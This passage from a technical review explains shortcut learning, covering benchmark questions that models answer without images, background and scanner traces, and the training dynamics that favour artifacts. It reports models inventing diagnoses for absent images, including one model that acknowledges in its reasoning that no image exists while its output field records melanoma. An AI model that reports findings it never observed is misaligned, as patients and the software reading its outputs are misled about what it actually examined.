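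The mirage score does not correct for guessing, unlike the measure that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used in their noun-deletion tests. VQA-RAD's questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model that scores 75% with images would keep two thirds of that score by guessing at random. On MedXpertQA-MM, which has five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 43.9% without images and 65.5% with them, a mirage score of 67. Subtracting the 20% expected from guessing from both scores lowers the share to 52%. The paper also reports that accuracy without images was always larger than the gain from adding them, but by its own counts Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM without images and gained 39.9 points with them. The models still did far better than chance without the images, but the headline average overstates how much of their performance comes from the text.

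In the strongest result, Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On the held-out test questions, it ranked first, ahead of all the frontier models that had access to the X-rays, and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. The held-out questions came from the same source as the training questions, so any patterns in the wording carried over. The radiologists had not trained on the benchmark's questions. Nobody has fully identified the cues, which may include how common each condition is as well as how the questions were phrased.

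When the researchers gave GPT-5.1 the same questions but told it that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. Of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, the model did better without the note in 23, worse in 5 and equally well in 2. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model behaving as though it sees an image uses patterns that it does not use when it knowingly guesses. The note may also make the model more cautious, and the researchers did not examine the model's internals to find out. In either case, a benchmark designer who finds weak questions by asking a model to guess will miss some of them.

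### Removing the compromised questions

The team also proposed a cleaning procedure, B-Clean, which deletes every question that any of the models being compared answered correctly without the image. With three models, this removed about three quarters of each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
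| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

The order of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks, so the original rankings depended partly on correct answers that did not require the image. But the number of deleted questions is a poor measure of how many were faulty. If three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on about 49% of questions (1 − 0.8³), and the procedure would delete all of those.

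GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random guessing. The cleaning alone can cause this, because it keeps questions that the model answered wrongly when it had only the text, and the model fails them again if it gives the same answers with the image. Asadi and colleagues say the cleaned scores are only for comparing the models used in the cleaning, not for measuring visual ability in absolute terms.

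### Knowledge, memory and the image

A doctor could also answer some of these questions correctly without the image, because the case description may be enough. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) describes a case in which GPT-5-mini received a blank picture in place of a heart tracing. The model reported a slow heartbeat, with the upper chambers beating faster than the lower ones, and reached the correct diagnosis, probably from the clinical details in the question. Its medical knowledge was sound, but it invented the findings it cited as evidence. If a patient's tracing did not match the typical case, the same method would give a wrong diagnosis with equally convincing evidence.

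Researchers can test whether a model uses the image it is given by changing that image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) compared covering the part of an X-ray relevant to the question with covering an irrelevant part. Of nine models, three ignored the image, five used it for some findings but not others, and one behaved inconsistently. A text-only model was about as accurate as a radiologist, so accuracy did not distinguish models that read the scan from those that relied on the name of the finding. A model that passes this test could still be relying on traces of the hospital or scanner in the image, which the next section discusses.

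Rewarding a model for correct answers can make it rely more on text. In Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, the most accurate of three versions of a model, at 58.8%, was the one trained by reinforcement learning on medical questions with images. Its sensitivity to the image fell from 48.2% before the training to 39.8% after.

The other objection is that models have seen the test questions before, which does happen. BenchMarker found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online, probably an undercount, since the tool missed many items that people could find by hand. Asadi and colleagues found that telling Gemini 3 Pro which benchmark a question came from raised its accuracy on questions given without their images. That could come from remembered questions or from familiarity with the benchmark's style.

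Memorisation cannot account for the chest X-ray result, because the text-only model came out about nine months before the benchmark and the researchers tested it on questions that were not in its training set. The options-only results are also evidence against memorisation. Given only MMLU-Pro's answer options, Chandak and colleagues' model scored 23% before training and 41% after it, so much of its success came from patterns it learned from other items. Some of those patterns may come from near-copies of the test questions, which would be a fault in the benchmark even if the model had never seen it before.

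### Video questions and newer models

Video benchmarks have the same weakness, though its size depends on what counts as a shortcut. In *Video-Oasis*, Lim, Shim and colleagues (2026) examined 24,416 questions from 14 benchmarks and removed 54% of them as "solvable without visual input or temporal context". Most of the removed questions did need some visual information. The team ran six tests, which included giving models only the middle frame, giving them captions of the video and shuffling the frames. A question failed a test if all three models used in it answered correctly.

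The test with no video, sound or captions flagged 2,751 questions, or 11%. Luck explains little of this, because three models guessing at random among four options would all be right on fewer than 2% of questions. The paper's finding that 92.7% of questions were solvable by at least one model in at least one test means very little, because eighteen random guesses at a four-option question would include a correct one more than 99% of the time.

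Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Index*, ran a much larger audit with newer models, taking up to 300 questions from each of 115 video benchmarks. They first gave Claude Opus 5 only the answer options, then gave both it and Gemini 3.5 Flash the question and options without the video. They counted a benchmark as broken at a given stage if the best score at that stage came within 5 points of Gemini 3.5 Flash's score with the video. The options alone broke 17 benchmarks, and adding the question broke another 13. Five more broke when models could also learn from the benchmark's other questions, many of which were near-duplicates.

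Newer benchmarks did worse. Of those from 2025 and 2026, 34% broke without any video, compared with 19% of those released up to 2024. The increase came from the question text and the overlap between questions, while the answer options broke about 15% of both groups. Song and colleagues suspect that the cause is language models, which now write or revise many benchmark questions. Some of the breaks, especially those from options alone, were on benchmarks where even the model with the video scored close to chance, so they may reflect very hard questions as much as ones that give away the answer.

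Newer models differ widely in what they do when an image is missing. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) told GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that an image was attached when none was, and asked for a diagnosis. The prompts combined three types of medical image with twelve descriptions of the patient's age, sex and race. GPT-5.4 invented diagnoses for all 36 combinations, Claude for 6, and Gemini only rarely.

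The patient's description often determined the diagnosis. When the patient was a 65-year-old white man asking about a "skin mole", Claude diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 responses. When Vohra changed "mole" to "lesion", it gave no diagnosis. Melanoma is more common in older white men, so the answer may reflect accurate statistics, a bias in the training data, or both, and the experiment could not separate them. In 62 of the 94 responses, Claude acknowledged in its written reasoning that there was no image, but still entered melanoma in the diagnosis field. Software that read only that field would have recorded a melanoma diagnosis made without an image.

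Developers can train models to decline more often. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reduced the rate of answers without valid image evidence from 45–88% to 3–18% across ten models, though the trained models also refused some questions that came with the right image. Declining when the image is absent is a useful safeguard, but a model can still rely on the wording to answer when the image is present.

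## How scenes, cameras and hospitals give away what a picture shows

A model that does use the image to answer can still rely on the wrong part of it. A photograph carries traces of where someone took it, where it was published and which camera and software produced the file. *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) uses "capture bias" to mean the effects of the device and the collector's preferences for viewpoint and lighting.

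### What surrounds the animal

People mostly photograph cows in pastures. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave a commercial image-labelling service three photographs of cows. For a cow in an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For two photographs of cows by the sea, the top five labels did not include "cow", and for one of them the labels did not include any animal.

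Three hand-picked photographs are weak evidence, so the team ran a larger test with camera traps. These are fixed cameras that take a picture when something warm or moving passes, so no photographer chooses the framing and the background at each site hardly changes. The dataset had 57,868 images from 20 sites in the American Southwest, with labels for 15 kinds of animal. The team trained a classifier on images taken at ten of the sites on even-numbered days, then tested it on images from the same sites on odd-numbered days and from nine new sites in the same region.

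| What the classifier received | Error at familiar sites | Error at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Image cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The odd-day images are an ordinary held-out test set, and testing on them alone would have missed most of the problem. Each site has its own mix of species, so the background at a familiar site is a clue to the animal. But with most of the background cropped away, the error at new sites was still more than double the error at familiar ones. The sites also differed in camera, flash and viewing angle. The experiment therefore shows that the classifier depended on familiar conditions, but not how much of this came from the background.

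To isolate the effect of the background, researchers have to change it while keeping the object. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, did this with photographs from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled images from the web. They sorted some of the photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, fish and vehicle, and separated the objects from their backgrounds. Models trained on the backgrounds alone classified around 40% to 50% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 11% for guessing.

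To test whether models trained on whole photographs use these clues, Xiao and colleagues pasted objects onto new backgrounds. Because the pasting itself can confuse a model, they made one set with backgrounds from other photographs of the same class and another with backgrounds from random classes. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, scored 96.3% on the original photographs, 89.9% with same-class backgrounds and 75.6% with random ones. The first drop is mostly due to the editing, and the further 14-point drop is due to the loss of a matching background.

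For 87.5% of the objects, the team also found at least one background that made a model name the background's class instead of the object's. The team searched for the worst case, so this figure is weak evidence of how often ordinary photographs mislead a model.

Newer models still have the weakness. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, pasted objects onto 1,137 ImageNet backgrounds and tested 35 models, including some trained on captions. They also measured how unrelated each object was to its background. An image classifier stores a vector for every class it can name, and classes that look alike tend to have similar vectors. The distance between classes *i* and *j*, with vectors *u*ᵢ and *u*ⱼ, was

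Dᵢⱼ = 1 − (uᵢ · uⱼ) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖uⱼ‖),

averaged over ten classifiers after putting them on a common scale. All 35 models became less accurate as this distance grew, losing about 9 to 19 points between the closest and the most distant pairings. When the team measured distance with WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, the curve looked different. The steady decline therefore holds for visual similarity as classifiers represent it, and not for every sense in which a cow and a beach are unrelated.

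### When the background is fair evidence

Backgrounds also help models give right answers for good reasons. In Bersch and colleagues' tests, placing an object on a plain background lowered models' accuracy by about 12 to 16 points. Xiao and colleagues estimated that, for about 35% of the images, models trained on ordinary photographs needed the background to classify the image correctly. Training on random backgrounds nearly eliminated this reliance but made the model less accurate on ordinary photographs.

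Whether a model should use the background depends on its purpose, as with the pear grower's dates. A biologist who keeps the same ten camera traps running for years can reasonably let a model learn which species pass each one. That knowledge won't help with an eleventh camera and may make the model less accurate there. A system that warns drivers about animals on the road has to recognise a cow on asphalt, where its usual surroundings are missing and a mistake is most dangerous.

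### Where the photograph came from

Some clues have nothing to do with the scene. PASCAL VOC, a well-known image-recognition benchmark, consists of photographs collected automatically from the photo-sharing site Flickr. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined an older type of classifier trained on it. Using heatmaps of the pixels that influenced each answer (covered in a later section), they found that the classifier recognised many horses by a copyright tag, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse photographs. The classifier stopped answering "horse" when they removed the tag from a horse photograph, and it answered "horse" when they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a car.

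The tag identifies a photograph's owner, and it predicted horses only because of whose photographs the program happened to collect. The test photographs also came from Flickr, so relying on the tag raised the test score. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), neither the organisers nor the participants noticed this for many years.

A visible tag is an extreme case, but whole datasets also have recognisable styles. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained a classifier to tell which of twelve datasets a photograph came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing. If each dataset were a fair sample of the visual world, the classifier should have done little better than guessing.

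Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with much larger collections that researchers had built to be diverse. In the main version, they trained a neural network on a million images each from YFCC (photographs from Flickr), CC (images and captions from the web) and DataComp (images and captions from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages). The network identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. As a control, they split a single dataset at random into several pretend datasets. No network could learn to tell which one a new image came from, so the real datasets must differ in some consistent way.

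Liu and He argued that the network had learned something about what the images show, partly because its internal features were also useful for recognising objects. This is harder to reconcile with their findings that a network with only 7,000 parameters scored 72.4%, while twenty human experts averaged only 45.4%. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, suspected that image size explained the network's accuracy. The three collections contain images of different typical sizes, and resizing them to the network's standard 224 × 224 pixels leaves faint traces of the original size.

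They trained three networks on the same task, which scored 84% to 87%, and then ran several tests:

- They generated 1,000 meaningless textures at 100 × 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp. The networks assigned 746 to 831 of them to DataComp.
- They generated another 1,000 at 640 × 640 pixels, a size common in CC. The networks assigned 493 to 571 of those to CC.
- They reduced every real image to 112 × 112 pixels before enlarging it to the standard size, to blur the traces. Accuracy fell to between 68% and 72%.

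These tests show that image size accounts for part of the result. Saleknia and Sabokrou go further and conclude that the content of the collections hardly differs. They took features from DINOv2, an image model less sensitive to such traces, and used a program to sort the images into three groups without source labels. The groups matched the sources for only 47% of images. But a simple classifier trained on the same features identified the source of 67%, so the features contain more information about the source than the grouping revealed. Some of that information may be about content, such as the difference between holiday photographs and product pictures.

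A recognisable source, like an annotator's writing habits, is a collection artifact only when it predicts the label. This happens, for example, if a developer takes all the pictures of horses from one website and all the pictures of cars from another.

### Cameras and compression

Models can detect other technical properties of an image besides its size. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) studied 47 image encoders, models that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other software to use. Many were of the same type as CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. The researchers saved ImageNet photographs with six settings of JPEG, a common compression format, and people can hardly see the differences between the results. A simple classifier given only an encoder's numbers identified the setting more than 80% of the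 time for CLIP-type encoders, compared with 17% for guessing.

The camera itself was harder to recognise. A photograph's subject can reveal the camera, since people tend to photograph birds with long lenses. The researchers therefore covered the central 95% of each picture. They also made sure no photographer had pictures in both the training and test sets. With any of the CLIP-type encoders, a classifier could still pick the right manufacturer out of nine from the remaining border more than 20% of the time, and with a few encoders more than 30%, compared with 11% for guessing.

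Ramos and colleagues then tested whether these traces affect object recognition. They classified each test photograph by taking a vote among the training photographs with the most similar numbers. Accuracy rose when only the training photographs of the correct class had the same JPEG setting as the test photograph, and fell when only those of the wrong classes did. Assigning the settings at random, so that they were not linked to the classes, made little difference.

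Real cameras produced a similar effect. The team photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. The task was to match a photograph to its partner from the other camera. One encoder succeeded almost every time when all the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the partner. When they came from the same type of camera as the photograph being matched, its success rate fell below 85%, because it rated some pictures of different things as more similar than two pictures of the same thing.

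The 2025 study did not establish why encoders retain these traces. In a follow-up, *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether encoders learn the traces because camera settings correlate with subjects. In about 40 million web images that still had their camera data, pictures of football tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and exposure times differed between pictures of birds and pictures of kitchens. Some of these correlations would appear in any representative collection, since spectators photograph football from far away.

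The researchers tested cause and effect by linking compression to class themselves. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings, applied it to a varying share of that class's training images, and gave the rest random settings. When all the settings were random, the trained model's features contained almost no information about compression. As the link grew stronger, the features contained more, and accuracy on the original test images eventually fell. But accuracy rose on test images compressed under the same scheme. A developer who collected training and test images together would have seen only the rise in accuracy.

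The researchers had linked only JPEG settings to the classes, but it also became easier to tell from the model's features how an image had been resized and which company made the camera. The model had apparently come to rely on fine pixel detail in general.

### Hospitals and scanners

Sick and healthy patients are often scanned in different places, so traces of the equipment can become a clue to the diagnosis. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images were labeled as pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the others. A neural network could identify an X-ray's source more than 99.9% of the time.

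The team measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Ranking patients by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai patient above every other patient, would have achieved 0.861 on the pooled test set. The pneumonia model reached 0.931 on that set but only 0.815 on X-rays from a third source, Indiana University.

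The hospital where a patient was scanned is evidence of whether they have pneumonia, because pneumonia was more common among people scanned at Mount Sinai. But a doctor there needs to know which of her patients have it, and the hospital-only rule gives everyone at the same hospital the same score, so its AUC within either hospital is exactly 0.5.

In early COVID-19 datasets, an X-ray's source was even more closely linked to its label. Developers often took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from new public collections and X-rays of other patients from older ones. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained models on this kind of data in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). The models were very accurate on held-out images from the same collections and much less accurate on images from other hospitals. Heatmaps showed that the models relied partly on the edges of the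 images and on the letters that radiographers add to mark left and right. The researchers also warned that testing a model at a new hospital can fail to reveal this problem, because some of the same clues may predict the disease there too.

Hospitals cannot avoid the problem just by buying the same model of scanner. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, studied a newer technique that sends laser pulses into the body and records the ultrasound the tissue gives off. They compared four machines of the same model and found differences in noise, laser energy and faulty sensors. They had scans from two of the machines, covering 295 people, about half of whom had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs.

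After the team corrected the scans for the known faults, a neural network could still tell the two machines apart perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0. When given all the laser wavelengths, it reached 0.98 even from squares of 3 × 3 millimetres, about 1% of the original area. Detecting the disease was much harder, with an AUC of about 0.77.

In the full dataset, a similar share of people had the disease on each machine, 55% on one and 49% on the other. The researchers therefore created stronger links by choosing which patients to include. They measured the link with the phi coefficient:

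φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)),

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of sick and healthy people scanned on the first machine, and *c* and *d* are the same numbers for the second. If both machines scanned equally many people and half of everyone was sick, a φ of 0.5 would mean that 75% of the people on one machine were sick and 25% on the other.

A disease model trained on data with a link of this strength did well only when the test data had a link at least as strong in the same direction. Its AUC fell steadily as the link in the test data weakened or reversed. It called too many people sick if their data came from one machine, and too many healthy if their data came from the other. Some bias appeared even at a strength of 0.25, which in the same example would mean 62.5% and 37.5%. When the link was complete, the model's answers depended only on the machine. A model trained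 on data without a link performed about equally well on both machines, even though the differences between them were still detectable.

The two machines were different versions of the same model, so identical ones might be harder to tell apart. Still, a hospital network could easily produce a link of 0.25 without intending to, for example by putting one machine in a specialist clinic and another in a general ward.

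### Larger and more varied collections

Collecting more data in the same way can make an artifact easier to learn. Liu and He's network became better at identifying an image's source as they trained it on more images. Stojnić and colleagues compared the usual version of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, with the full collection of about 14 million images. In the full collection, compression settings were slightly more closely linked to the classes, and models trained on it were more sensitive to camera and compression traces. The models' training recipes also differed slightly, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment with artificial links.

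In Xiao and colleagues' tests, random backgrounds lowered accuracy by 6 to 14 points for models trained on all of ImageNet and by 13 to 22 points for models trained only on nine broad classes. A preliminary follow-up found no evidence that either the number of images or the finer division into classes explained the difference.

Variety helps when it breaks the link between a trace and a label. Stojnić and colleagues selected three sets of 6.4 million web images each, which differed in how strongly camera settings were linked to subjects. Models trained on the set with the weakest link recognised objects best and tended to be less affected by camera differences. Adding sources without regard to the labels can have the opposite effect. A model trained only on X-rays from Mount Sinai, or only on those from the National Institutes of Health, could not have used the hospital as a clue to pneumonia,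 but a model trained on the pooled dataset could.

Bender and colleagues accordingly separate how easily a model can detect which machine made a scan from how well the machine predicts the label. G-AUDIT, an auditing method described later, uses the same distinction. Using scans from many machines would make each machine less useful as a clue, provided that every machine scanned enough sick people and enough healthy ones. Balancing the total numbers of sick and healthy people is not enough, because all the sick people could still have been scanned on the same machine.

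Generated images can also have this problem. Stojnić and colleagues trained models on pictures from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, after saving them all with the same JPEG settings. The models were about as sensitive to compression and resizing as models trained on real photographs, perhaps because the generator had learned to reproduce the traces in its training data.

Even images from a single scanner can change over time, because its sensors wear out and its software is updated. If a study scans its patients in spring and its healthy volunteers in autumn, a model could learn to tell the two groups apart by these changes in the scanner.

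## Why training picks up the artifact instead of the task

A model can learn to answer from annotators' habits, question wording or scanner traces instead of the intended feature. Which of these it uses depends partly on how reliable each one is in the training data and partly on how neural networks learn.

### A worked example

Return to the pear grower, and suppose that her team photographed one pear in ten on the wrong day. The shadows then match the label 90% of the time. Suppose too that the photographs are blurred, so that the model's reading of the skin matches the label only 80% of the time. Half of the pears are ripe. Given a pear's true ripeness, the two clues are independent, so a misleading shadow makes a misread skin no more or less likely. In 1,000 photographs, the clues would turn out like this:

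| Answer from shadows | Answer from skin | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 720 |
| right | wrong | 180 |
| wrong | right | 80 |
| wrong | wrong | 20 |

The best prediction adds the two clues together and weights each by its log-odds, the logarithm of how often it is right divided by how often it is wrong:

shadows: ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20

skin: ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39

The model adds a clue's weight if the clue points to "ripe" and subtracts it if the clue points to "unripe". For a pear with hard shadows but unripe-looking skin, the total is 2.20 − 1.39 = 0.81, which corresponds to a 69% probability of "ripe". This matches the table, where the shadows are right in 180 of the 260 disagreements. Because the shadows have the larger weight, the model follows them whenever the two clues disagree. Its answers are therefore identical to those of the shadow rule, and 90% of them are right.

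Training moves towards these weights because they give the lowest average loss. Using both clues gives a loss of 0.25, compared with 0.33 for shadows alone and 0.50 for skin alone. The model therefore learns to use the skin as well, and its confidence rises to 97% when skin and shadows agree, but the skin never changes the model's answer.

If the grower then installs the camera in an orchard where the weather has nothing to do with ripeness, the shadows match the label half the time and accuracy falls to 50%. Predictions based on the skin alone would still have been 80% accurate.

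### Features that are easy to extract

In this example, the network learns the artifact instead of the task because the artifact is the more reliable clue. Networks can also do this when the artifact is equally or less reliable, if it is easier to extract from the input. Researchers call this tendency to learn simple rules first, and often to stop there, *simplicity bias*.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) demonstrated an extreme form of this bias. In one test, each image combined a handwritten 0 or 1 with a photograph of a car or truck, and either half alone was enough to predict the label perfectly. Randomising the vehicles after training left the networks' AUC at 1.00, while randomising the digits reduced it to about 0.5, the level of guessing. Larger networks and standard forms of regularisation did not help. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning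 in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a way to find networks that do respond to the vehicles, so such solutions existed but ordinary training did not find them.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguished a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily a model can extract it. In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the class. Some reliance on each shape was therefore justified, but when the circle was larger, an image classifier relied on it more than the best possible classifier would, even if the square predicted the class better.

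Linear models showed little of this bias in similar tests on artificial data. A single layer of nonlinear units produced it, and more layers made it stronger. Hermann and colleagues suggest that models may favour backgrounds because they usually fill more of a photograph than the animal does. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) extends the idea to realistic datasets by measuring how closely a feature matches the patterns a network learns fastest.

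### When the artifact leaves little to learn

A feature that a network learns early can also prevent it from learning others. With the logarithmic loss described earlier, each photograph changes the model's score by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. This factor is 0.5 when the model gives both labels equal probability, 0.1 when p is 0.9, and 0.01 when p is 0.99. Once the model can use shadows to label most of the photographs correctly with high confidence, those photographs contribute almost nothing more to training, even if the model has learned little about skin.

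*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this *gradient starvation*, after the gradient, the signal used to adjust each parameter during training. The researchers trained a network on brightened pictures of dogs and darkened pictures of cats, then tested it on unaltered pictures. The test showed that learning to use brightness had kept the network from learning the other features.

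*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives an example with two features, the horizontal and vertical positions of points on a plane. The points formed two interlocking crescents, one for each class. When no straight line could separate the crescents, a network learned a curved boundary that used both positions. The researchers then moved the crescents slightly apart, so that a straight line just fitted between them, and the network used only the horizontal position. Longer training, a different optimiser and several common forms of regularisation did not restore the curved boundary.

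The paper also proves a general result for a simplified network with two features whose learning is linked:

dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0,

where s₁ is the strength of the stronger feature and z₂* is the trained network's response to the weaker one. Making the stronger feature stronger thus leaves the network responding less to the weaker one.

In the 90/80 example, starvation would only slow training down. The shadows are misleading in one photograph in ten, and those photographs keep producing a large gradient, so a simple model with only those two inputs still reaches the best weights eventually. The problem is worse when exceptions are very rare, or when a model has enough other inputs to memorise them.

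### When the intended feature is perfect

Even if the skin gave the right answer every time, and a model could reach zero loss from it alone, the model might still use the shadows. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear model on 1,000 examples, each a list of 300 numbers. One number always gave the label. Another matched the label 90% of the time but was ten times as large, and the remaining 298 were random noise.

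The model classified every training example correctly, but its accuracy was below 40%, worse than guessing, on test data where the artifact matched the label only 10% of the time. It had used the artifact for most of the training examples and memorised the exceptions by their noise. Puli and colleagues attribute this to the fact that training approaches the smallest weights that classify every example correctly by a given margin. The artifact's values were ten times as large, so even a small weight on it changed the model's output a lot.

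Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, found two reasons why training can pick up the artifact in simple tasks, and proved their results for linear classifiers. In their example, most photographs show cows on grass or camels on sand, but a few show either animal in the other's setting. One reason is that a classifier needs larger weights to separate many animals by shape than to separate a few. It can keep its weights small by using the background for the typical photographs and relying on shape mainly for the exceptions.

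The other reason is the order of learning. At the start of training, every example has about the same loss, so the first updates increase the artifact's weight in proportion to p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, where p is now the share of examples the artifact matches. This is 0 for an uninformative artifact and 0.8 for one that matches 90%. Later updates can correct the error, but by then the gradients are shrinking. The artifact's influence relative to the intended feature fades only as 1/ln t, where t is training time. The influence left after 1,000 steps would not halve until about step 1,000,000, since ln(1,000,000) is twice ln(1,000).

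To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues started with a balanced set of images and copied the ones whose artifact matched the label until these outnumbered the others ten to one. The copies contained no new information, but networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the artifact.

### Selection and common causes

These mechanisms explain why a model uses a link between a trace and a label, but not how the link got into the data. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) describes two sources of non-causal links, common causes and selection.

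A common cause affects both the trace and the label. In the pear example, that cause is the timetable, which determined both the weather and the ripeness of the pears in front of the camera. An annotator can also be the common cause, as in Chen and colleagues' study, where one annotator favoured both words like "might" and the label "neutral".

Selection creates a link between a feature and the label by leaving items out. Veitch and colleagues give the example of a dataset that includes only films with at least 100 reviews. Suppose there are 100 horror films and 100 romantic comedies, and half of each are good. Every romantic comedy reaches 100 reviews, but only 40 of the good horror films and 5 of the bad ones do. In the dataset, 89% of horror films are good, compared with 50% of romantic comedies, so a model may learn that the word "zombie" predicts a high rating. In the notation of *Underspecification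 in Language Modeling Tasks* (2022), the model learns P(Y | X, S = 1) instead of P(Y | X), where X is the input, Y is the label and S = 1 means the item is in the dataset.

Quality checks can also introduce artifacts. *Generative multitask learning mitigates target-causing confounding* (2022) discusses a replication of ImageNet's test set whose makers matched images by the share of annotators who accepted the label. Acceptance depends on both the image and the label, so matching on it can create a link between them that exists only in the dataset.

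Artifacts that come from annotators and artifacts that come from filtering need different repairs. If a dataset records who annotated each item, researchers can compare items annotated by the same person, which removes the annotator as a common cause. But if a filter excluded some films, recording more about the films that remain does not recover the missing ones.

The right test for whether a model ignores an artifact depends on how the artifact became correlated with the label. Suppose developers want a model to predict how helpful readers will find a product review without using the review's sentiment. If sentiment and helpfulness are linked only because both depend on the type of product, a model that ignores sentiment should give positive and negative reviews the same distribution of predictions. If they are linked only because of how reviews were selected for the dataset, the distributions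 should match among reviews that are equally helpful. This second test also applies when the label shapes the text, as in SNLI, where workers knew the label before they wrote. Veitch and colleagues warn that training a model to pass the wrong test may leave it using the artifact or make it discard useful information.

### Why more of the same data does not help

With a larger sample from the grower's timetable, the trained weights would be closer to 2.20 and 1.39, and the weight on the shadows would still be the larger of the two.

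More data can help when the intended feature is the better predictor but is harder to learn. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the labels in as few bits as possible:

total cost = L + N × D

L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of examples, and D is the extra cost per example of predicting less well than the best possible rule. A simple artifact has a small L, which matters most when there are few examples. The intended feature takes over once N exceeds

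(L_intended − L_artifact) / (D_artifact − D_intended).

If the task's rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the artifact's but saves 0.1 bits per example, it becomes the better choice beyond 10,000 examples. In the pear example, the skin is a worse predictor than the shadows, so the skin rule uses more bits per example and no amount of data makes it the better choice.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits with colours and watermarks added. Across many versions of the task, the dataset size at which networks switched features correlated at 0.976 with the predicted size. In some versions, more data moved the networks from colour to the shape of the digit, as the designers would want. In others, it moved them from shape to the watermarks, which were hard to learn but showed which source an image came from. Similarly, a model could need a large dataset before it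 learns to use the traces a hospital's scanner leaves in images. The theory assumes that a model uses one kind of feature at a time, but the networks shifted gradually.

### Larger models and pretraining

A larger model may read the intended feature more accurately. If the pear model's reading of the skin improved from 80% to 95%, the skin's best weight would rise to 2.94, and the model would follow the skin whenever the cues disagreed. But a larger model can also memorise more exceptions. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) shows how this can favour a solution that uses the artifact for most examples and memorises the rest.

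Recent evidence on model size is mixed. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 models that match images with text, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. They measured *worst-group accuracy*, a model's accuracy on the subgroup it handles worst. (In the 90/80 example this is 0%, because the model gets every pear with a misleading shadow wrong.) In one benchmark, CelebA, models identify hair colour in portraits, where gender is a misleading clue. In the other, UrbanCars, they identify types of car, where both the background and a nearby object can mislead.

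| Benchmark | Correlation with model size | Average change when only size increased |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary accuracy | 0.68 | +2.6 points |
| CelebA, worst group | 0.48 | −0.6 points |
| UrbanCars, worst group | 0.05 | −4.2 points |

The last column comes from 26 comparisons between models that shared the same design and training data. The UrbanCars average combines 12 improvements and 13 declines, so it is better evidence that the effect of size is unreliable than that it is harmful.

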